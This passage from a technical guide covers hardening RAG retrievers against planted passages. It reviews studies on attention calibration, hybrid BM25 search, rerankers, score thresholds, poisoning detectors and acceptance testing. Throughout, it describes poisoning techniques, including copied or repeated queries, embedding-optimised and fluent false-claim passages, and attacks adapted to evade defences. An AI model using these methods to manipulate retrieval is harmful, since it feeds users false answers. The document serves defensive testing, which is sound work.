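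To run this test, an operator can take a few hundred real queries about one subject, average the embeddings of half of them, and add the resulting vector to a copy of the index. The operator then measures the share of the remaining queries that return this vector in the top-k. If the retriever uses cosine similarity, the vector should be scaled to length 1. If it uses an unscaled dot product, the vector also needs a realistic length, and Ben-Tov and Sharif used one that 99% of genuine passages don't exceed. The result isn't a strict upper limit, because another vector might reach the top-k for more queries and a real planted passage might have a longer vector. Comparing it with the result for copied queries on the same held-out half shows how much of the risk an audit of hand-made edits would miss.

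## Making the ranking harder to manipulate, and checking that it worked

An operator can intervene when documents enter the index, when the encoder processes them, during the search, and when the language model writes its answer. No single step stops every kind of edit. Removing position bias doesn't remove a retriever's sensitivity to copied query words. BM25, for example, has no position bias but directly rewards copied query words. In the toy passage, writing the query-like sentence three times raised the score exactly as much as tripling its weight, so an attacker can make up for a lost position advantage by repeating the sentence. Operators therefore have to address and test the two weaknesses separately.

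### Before the text reaches the encoder

The first defense is to control who can add text. The system around the search library has to store each chunk's source, author and upload date alongside its vector. It can then restrict sensitive questions to reviewed sources, limit how many of the top-k passages come from one author, and trace an attacker's other uploads once somebody notices a planted passage. A per-author limit would weaken attacks like the one in *PoisonedRAG*, which planted five texts for each question, unless the attacker used five accounts. It would do little for an index of the open web, where one person can run many sites. Controlling who can add text also fails when someone takes over a trusted account.

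The encoder should process only text that people can see. A web page can contain white text on a white background, comments in its code, or zero-width characters, and extraction software may pass all of these to the encoder. Indexing only the text visible in a browser prevents attackers from hiding copied queries from readers. Some hidden text is legitimate, such as image descriptions for blind readers, and operators can keep it in a separate field.

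Deleting repeated phrases within a chunk would counter one of the easiest edits, since three copies of a query were far more effective than one in Tamber and Lin's tests. Exact matching would reduce three copies to one, but it would miss three paraphrases. Duplicates in different documents are harder because a similarity check can match a genuine passage with a copy that has one false detail, but can't show which version is true. Keeping the version from the more trusted source is a reasonable default, although it may delay corrections.

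The PosIR results showed that shorter chunks reduce position bias, but they also give more weight to a query copied into the text. Chunks of a few hundred tokens are a sensible compromise, and keeping them similar in length prevents a planted passage from ranking higher just because it is shorter than its competitors. Attackers can still upload very short documents, so operators may want to set a minimum length or check these documents separately.

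Labels should come from fields that the operator controls. In the tests on annual reports, much of the benefit came from the company and year, which a filing system can supply from its own records. If the system copies titles from the documents, whoever writes a title also writes the opening of every chunk in that document. However, using only trusted fields gives outside documents poorer labels, so they may rank lower than they deserve.

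The studies discussed below didn't measure how much any of these steps lowers success at k. The steps are sound precautions, but an operator won't know how much they help in a given system without testing them.

### Evening out the encoder's attention

A team that trains its own retriever can spread the evidence evenly across positions in the training passages. For models that are already trained, *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to adjust the attention while the model encodes a passage, without retraining. It refines an earlier method by Schuhmacher and colleagues that divides the passage into "baskets" of, for example, 128 tokens and evens out the attention that the pooling token gives to each basket.

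For a token with original attention weight a, the fully calibrated weight is

c = (a / A) · (1 − s) / B,

where A is the total attention on that token's basket, s is the pooling token's attention to itself, and B is the number of baskets. Every basket gets the same total, and the tokens within a basket keep their relative weights. A strength setting, λ, then mixes the calibrated and original weights:

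new weight = λc + (1 − λ)a.

Suppose the pooling token gives 0.40 of its attention to itself and 0.36, 0.15 and 0.09 to three baskets. Full calibration gives each basket 0.20. With λ at 0.5, the baskets get 0.28, 0.175 and 0.145, so the first gets about twice as much attention as the last, down from four times as much.

The earlier method also replaced the pooling token's attention to itself with a fixed share, which could do damage. In gte-multilingual-base, this self-attention is between 0.80 and 0.89 in the middle layers. Cutting it from 0.85 to one-sixth multiplies the weight of all other tokens by 5.6, for reasons unrelated to position. The new version doesn't change the self-attention.

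Michail and colleagues tested 24 combinations of settings on FineWeb-PosQ and chose medium-strength calibration (λ = 0.5) in the last half of the layers, with baskets of 128 tokens. The table shows nDCG@10 (times 100) and PSI before and after calibration.

| Model | Evidence at the beginning | In the middle | At the end | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-multilingual-base | 87.16 → 85.91 | 78.01 → 80.18 | 72.23 → 75.29 | 0.171 → 0.124 |
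| bge-m3 | 88.77 → 86.62 | 78.39 → 80.55 | 71.88 → 75.47 | 0.190 → 0.129 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 88.54 → 83.13 | 78.83 → 81.18 | 65.61 → 75.14 | 0.259 → 0.096 |

The average over the three positions rose by 1.2 to 2.2 points, but results for early evidence fell by 1.3 to 5.4 points. Users whose questions are mostly answered in the opening lines of documents would therefore get slightly worse results.

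PosIR is a fairer test, because Michail and colleagues didn't use it to choose the settings. When queries and documents were in the same language, gte-multilingual-base's PSI fell after calibration from 0.21 to 0.15 on the shortest documents and from 0.62 to 0.50 on the longest. Its overall nDCG@10 rose from 47.37 to 49.63. For bge-m3, PSI fell from 0.26 to 0.16 on the shortest documents and from 0.36 to 0.22 on the longest, and nDCG@10 rose from 55.96 to 56.56. PSI also fell at every length when queries in other languages searched English documents, while nDCG@10 rose 1.20 points for gte-multilingual-base and fell 0.08 for bge-m3. Uncalibrated bge-m3's PSI of 0.36 on the longest documents is lower than the 0.44 in Zeng and colleagues' own tests, so the two groups probably ran it differently. This doesn't affect the comparison before and after calibration, but the two groups' absolute figures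 can't be compared directly.

General retrieval quality hardly changed. On NanoBEIR, a set of 13 small benchmarks with 50 queries each, nDCG@10 fell by 0.15 points for gte-multilingual-base and 0.27 for bge-m3. Differences this small are probably within random variation, and most of these documents are too short for calibration to change much.

Stronger calibration can improve a retriever's PSI while making its rankings worse. With calibration at full strength, bge-m3's PSI on FineWeb-PosQ fell to 0.037, but its nDCG@10 for early evidence dropped from 88.77 to 77.30. A simpler alternative is to embed a document's chunks separately and average their vectors into a single vector. This lowered nDCG@10 on PosIR by 4.5 to 10.4 points, which is a good reason to index each chunk's vector separately instead.

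Michail and colleagues didn't test planted passages, but their formula suggests how calibration would affect them. A passage of up to 128 tokens has only one basket, so calibration doesn't change its attention weights. Most of Tamber and Lin's edited passages would fit in one basket even with three copies of the query, so their success rates would stay about the same. In a longer chunk, calibration should reduce the benefit of putting a copied query at the top but increase the effect of a copy at the end.

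Calibration makes encoding 6% to 9% slower and needs less than 1 MiB of extra memory, compared with 5 to 7 GiB for the earlier implementation. It applies only to passages, so it doesn't slow down searches. But the operator has to re-embed the whole collection and needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell embeddings don't normally provide.

Another option is to train the encoder on planted passages so that it learns to rank them lower. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes a way to generate such passages quickly enough for this training, and reports preliminary results in which the training reduced attack success without harming retrieval. These results do not show whether it also helps against other kinds of attack.

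### Rewriting the query

Many RAG systems have a language model reword the question before the search. Goyal and colleagues tested whether this reduces the biases in ColDeR. In simple rewriting, the model rephrases the question. In HyDE, the model writes a passage that might answer the question, and the system searches with that passage's embedding. In Query2Doc, the system searches with the question and such a passage joined together. In a variant called HyDE-CPT, the model first trains on the document the test passages came from.

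The table gives the average size of the t-statistic across six retrievers and four biases. The last three columns show how often each retriever scored the padded passage, which contains the answer, above the foil, a short passage that doesn't.

| Method | Mean size of t | RetroMAE | Contriever | COCO-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 8.72 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Simple rewriting | 4.02 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
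| HyDE | 6.95 | 2.8% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| Query2Doc | 6.15 | 2.8% | 3.2% | 18.0% |
| HyDE-CPT | 6.78 | 2.8% | 5.2% | 26.0% |

Simple rewriting more than halved the average t-statistic but hardly helped against the foils. Goyal and colleagues think it mainly made the scores noisier. Noise lowers t even if the preference stays the same. For example, with 200 pairs and a mean difference of 0.05, t is 7.1 if the standard deviation is 0.10 and 3.5 if it is 0.20.

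They checked this by measuring the rank correlation between the scores and each surface property. After simple rewriting, the correlation with the answer's position rose by 373%, from a low 0.11, and the correlation with repeated query words more than doubled from 0.21. Simple rewriting therefore seems to mask these two biases rather than reduce them. Query2Doc had a similar problem with position, cutting t from 5.28 to 2.81 but raising the correlation by 55%. The preference for short passages did seem to weaken, as its correlation fell by 56% with HyDE and 48% with Query2Doc.

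HyDE-CPT's 26% for COCO-DR isn't a realistic target, because a live system doesn't know in advance which document has the answer and so can't train on it first. Even with that training, the foil scored higher in about three-quarters of pairs.

None of these tests involved an attacker's copy of the query. Rewriting the query should make such a copy match less exactly, but planted emails in Chang and colleagues' experiment reached the top five even though the agent often reworded the question. Rewriting also adds a call to a language model before the search can start. Better ordinary results may justify this delay, but the evidence for rewriting as a defence is weak.

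### Adding BM25 to dense search

Hybrid search combines a passage's dense score with its BM25 score, often as

score = α · dense + (1 − α) · BM25,

after scaling both to between 0 and 1 for each query. This lowers the rank of passages whose embeddings are close to the query's but which contain few of its words.

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested this on 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Each of 50 attacks planted two documents, one that looked harmless and one with harmful instructions, and a program optimised their wording for the embeddings. With dense search alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 attacks. With hybrid search, this happened in none of the attacks, whether α was 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. The count includes only cases where both documents appeared, so the harmful one may still have reached the top five on its own.

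The defence failed when Thornton also optimised the documents for word overlap. Both documents reached the top results in all 25 trials, at all three weights. The paper reports success rates of only 20% to 44% for this attack because it also requires the planted documents to stay out of most results for ordinary questions. An attacker who didn't mind the documents appearing there would have succeeded in every trial. These trials used a sample of 2,000 documents, so the planted ones had less competition than in the first experiment. On a Wikipedia sample of the same size, even documents optimised only for the embeddings reached the top five in all 25 trials, with or without BM25.

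An attacker can get word overlap without any optimisation by copying the query. In a passage of average length, BM25 multiplies the rarity value of each query word by

f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁),

where f is the number of times the word occurs and k₁ is a constant, often 1.2. The result is 1 for one occurrence, 1.57 for three, and never more than 2.2. A single copy of the query therefore earns credit for every query word, while further copies add less and less. BM25 limits the benefit of repetition but not of copying.

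Thornton also added keywords to the optimised documents in 25 configurations, none of which got both documents into the results. The added keywords made up at most 15% of each document's 300 to 350 tokens, and some didn't come from the query. This is a weaker edit than copying a whole query into a short passage, so it doesn't show that hybrid search stops that kind of copying.

Thornton recommends giving the dense score at most half the weight. But the attack on both scores succeeded most often (44%) when the dense score's weight was 0.3 and least often (20%) when it was 0.7. Thornton also didn't measure how the weights affect ordinary searches. Operators should therefore choose α by testing both clean and copied queries.

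### What a reranker adds

In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) tested hybrid search and reranking against an attack that uses more fluent text. The attacker takes a genuine passage about the question's subject, uses gradients to adjust the wording while keeping it natural, and adds a sentence with a false claim. Qian planted one passage per question among 361,000 others, with Contriever as the retriever. The table shows how often the planted passage reached the top ten and how often the language model endorsed the false answer. In the "adapted" columns, the attacker had also optimised the passage against the defence.

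| Defence | Top ten | Top ten, adapted | False answer | False answer, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | – | 57.5% | – |
| Hybrid search | 79.2% | – | 52.3% | – |
| Reranker | 73.2% | 79.4% | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 67.3% | 71.6% | 41.5% | 44.1% |

Hybrid search made much less difference here than in Thornton's first experiment, probably because a genuine passage on the subject already contains many of the query's words. The reranker helped more and added 120 milliseconds per search. Two larger rerankers reduced the top-ten rate to 68.9% and 68.4%, with delays of 180 and 340 milliseconds, but Qian didn't adapt the attack to them.

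Adapting the attack undid about half of the small reranker's improvement. Even without adaptation, the planted passage reached the top ten for two-thirds of questions with both defences in place. Contriever is unusually easy to attack, so these rates may be lower for other retrievers, but a reranker can't be the only defence. A reranker may also raise the rank of a passage that contains a copy of the query, since the rerankers in Tamber and Lin's tests responded strongly to such copies.

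### A minimum score in place of a fixed k

A system with a fixed k returns k passages even if none of them is relevant. A relevance threshold removes passages below a minimum score, so the system may return fewer than k, or none.

A score threshold matters most when the collection has little on a subject. Suppose the five best genuine passages for a question score between 0.35 and 0.42, and a planted passage scores 0.45. With a fixed k of 5 and no threshold, the system returns the planted passage first. With a threshold of 0.5, it returns nothing and can tell the user it found no answer. If the fifth-best genuine passage scored 0.70 instead, the planted one would miss the top five with or without a threshold.

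A threshold can't remove a planted passage that scores as well as genuine ones. In the email test by Chang and colleagues, a threshold of 0.80 would exclude the typical message with a copied query (0.76) but not the typical message with an optimised fragment (0.85). It might also exclude many useful emails.

Different models produce different ranges of scores, so operators should set the threshold with their own clean queries. One simple rule is to choose the score that 95% of known relevant passages exceed, which loses one relevant passage in twenty. Changes to the encoder, chunk size or calibration can shift the scores and require a new threshold.

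In a hybrid system, the threshold should apply to the unscaled dense score or the reranker's score, not to scores that the system has rescaled for each query. Rescaling sets the best dense score to 1 even when every passage is irrelevant.

### Detecting planted passages

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Unnatural wording raises it, so a perplexity filter works well against clumsily worded attacks. In Qian's tests, a filter with a limit of 50 flagged 94.2% of the passages from an earlier attack that had no fluency constraint, but only 8.7% of Qian's own. It also flagged nearly 5% of genuine passages, so it barely distinguished them from Qian's. Two learned detectors caught 31.6% and 34.2% of Qian's passages.

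People did only slightly better than the perplexity filter. Ten annotators with research experience in language processing flagged 14.7% of Qian's passages and 7.3% of genuine passages as suspicious. They flagged 83.3% of passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method, which doesn't preserve fluency.

Filters on embedding length remove passages with unusually long vectors. A simple limit would separate most of Li and colleagues' planted passages from genuine ones in Contriever, but in Dragon+, where the two had similar lengths, it would probably miss many planted passages or remove many genuine ones. With cosine similarity, attackers have no reason to produce long vectors, so a length filter would catch few planted passages.

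Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to recognise passages with copied queries, keywords or inserted sentences. Both used queries and passages from MS MARCO. They differed only in the inserted sentences, which were random MS MARCO sentences for one classifier and potentially hateful sentences for the other.

The first classifier missed at most 2.2% of passages with copied queries across seven test sets. On TREC-COVID, whose articles are unlike the classifier's training data, it missed 8.9% of passages with random sentences and 12.7% of those with hateful ones. The second classifier missed 12.2% to 26.3% of passages with random sentences, depending on the test set, and more than 10% of those with copied queries on SciFact and Climate-FEVER. It also wrongly flagged 12.6% of genuine passages in FiQA, perhaps because their informal language resembled the hateful examples. Changing one part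 of the training data therefore also affected how well the classifiers detected edits whose training examples had stayed the same.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem in a large collection. The first classifier wrongly flagged 1.2% of MS MARCO passages, which would be about 106,000 of the full 8.8 million. If the collection also contained 100 planted passages and the classifier found every one, only about one flagged passage in a thousand would be planted. It makes more sense to check only new uploads, or passages that have just entered the top-k for an important question, and to have a person review the flagged ones instead of deleting them.

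Operators can also monitor which queries retrieve a document. Thornton calculates the share of a document's appearances that come from sensitive queries, since a planted document may appear for those and almost nothing else. At a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, this method found 66.7% of planted documents in the Wikipedia collection but only 16.7% in the security collection. A genuine document about a sensitive subject can show the same pattern, which may explain the weaker result in the security collection. The method needs a history of queries, so it can't flag a planted document before people retrieve it.

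### Limiting one passage's influence on the answer

If a planted passage reaches the language model, the operator can still limit its effect. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, block attention between retrieved passages, so a planted passage can't alter how the model represents the others. The question and the answer can still draw on all the passages. In a test with Llama-8B and five passages per question, one of them planted, the share of questions from the Natural Questions dataset that got the attacker's answer fell from 41% to 17%, and accuracy rose from 33% to 37%.

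The method was less effective with two planted passages among the five, where the attacker's share fell only from 52% to 39%. It also lowered accuracy on clean questions until Dekel and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model. The method requires control of the model's attention, so operators can't use it with models they reach only through a company's interface.

Qian tested a method that works with any language model. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and the system takes a majority vote. With five passages, false answers fell from 57.5% to 38.2%, but answering took five times as long. Adding hybrid search and a reranker reduced false answers to 25.6%. Voting offers little protection if planted passages fill most of the top-k.

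### An acceptance test

An acceptance test determines whether a set of defences is good enough to go live. The operator makes two copies of the index, one with the current settings and one with the new ones, and decides before the test which results would count as a pass. The queries should come from real users and exclude any that were used to choose the calibration strength, hybrid weight or threshold, because settings often look better on the queries used to tune them.

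The planted passages should cover different weaknesses:

| Planted text | Position | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the query in a passage already ranked 5th to 20th | start, middle, end | small edits to relevant pages |
| One and three copies in an unrelated passage | start, middle, end | copying and repetition |
| A label that falsely matches the query, with a shuffled label as placebo | start, end | metadata-like text |
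| A short false answer to the question | whole passage | fluent text on the right subject |
| The average embedding of half the queries on one subject, tested on the other half | none | exposure to optimised passages |

The tester adds one item at a time and records its rank after dense search, hybrid search and reranking, and whether it passes the threshold. This shows which stage stopped it. The averaged embedding has no text, so the tester can use it only with dense search. The tester should report success at k separately for each combination of item type and position, because an attacker will choose the one that works best, and an average would hide it.

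Suppose calibration lowers the success rate of a copied query from 40% to 30% at the start of a passage and raises it from 10% to 30% at the end. PSI would fall because position no longer makes a difference, but PSI doesn't measure how many copies reach the top-k, which is still 30%.

The operator also runs clean queries on both indexes and compares nDCG@10, PSI, the share of queries that return nothing, and the number of genuine passages that the filters remove. Going by the placebo study of headings, detecting a loss as small as 0.01 in nDCG takes close to a thousand clean queries.

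The number of trials matters just as much when no attack succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015.

If an attack fails in all 200 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or up to 15 successes for an attacker who targets 1,000 questions. The upper limit is roughly 3/n after n trials without a success, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. Thornton's result of zero successes in 50 trials allows a rate of up to 5.8%.

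These figures apply only to independent trials. If the tester plants five passages for each of 40 queries, the 200 trials are not independent, because trials on the same query tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the effective sample size is 40 and the upper limit is 7.2%. Using 200 different queries for each combination of type and position is better.

Finally, someone who knows the defences and their exact settings should repeat the test and try to get around them. This tester can rewrite the passages to stay below the perplexity limit, match BM25 as well as the embeddings, or move the copied query to wherever calibration has raised the weight. The held-out queries should stay secret unless the operator expects attackers to know the exact questions. The operator should base the decision on this second round, because in Thornton's experiments an attack designed for hybrid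 search got both documents retrieved in all 25 trials, after the original attack had failed in all 50.
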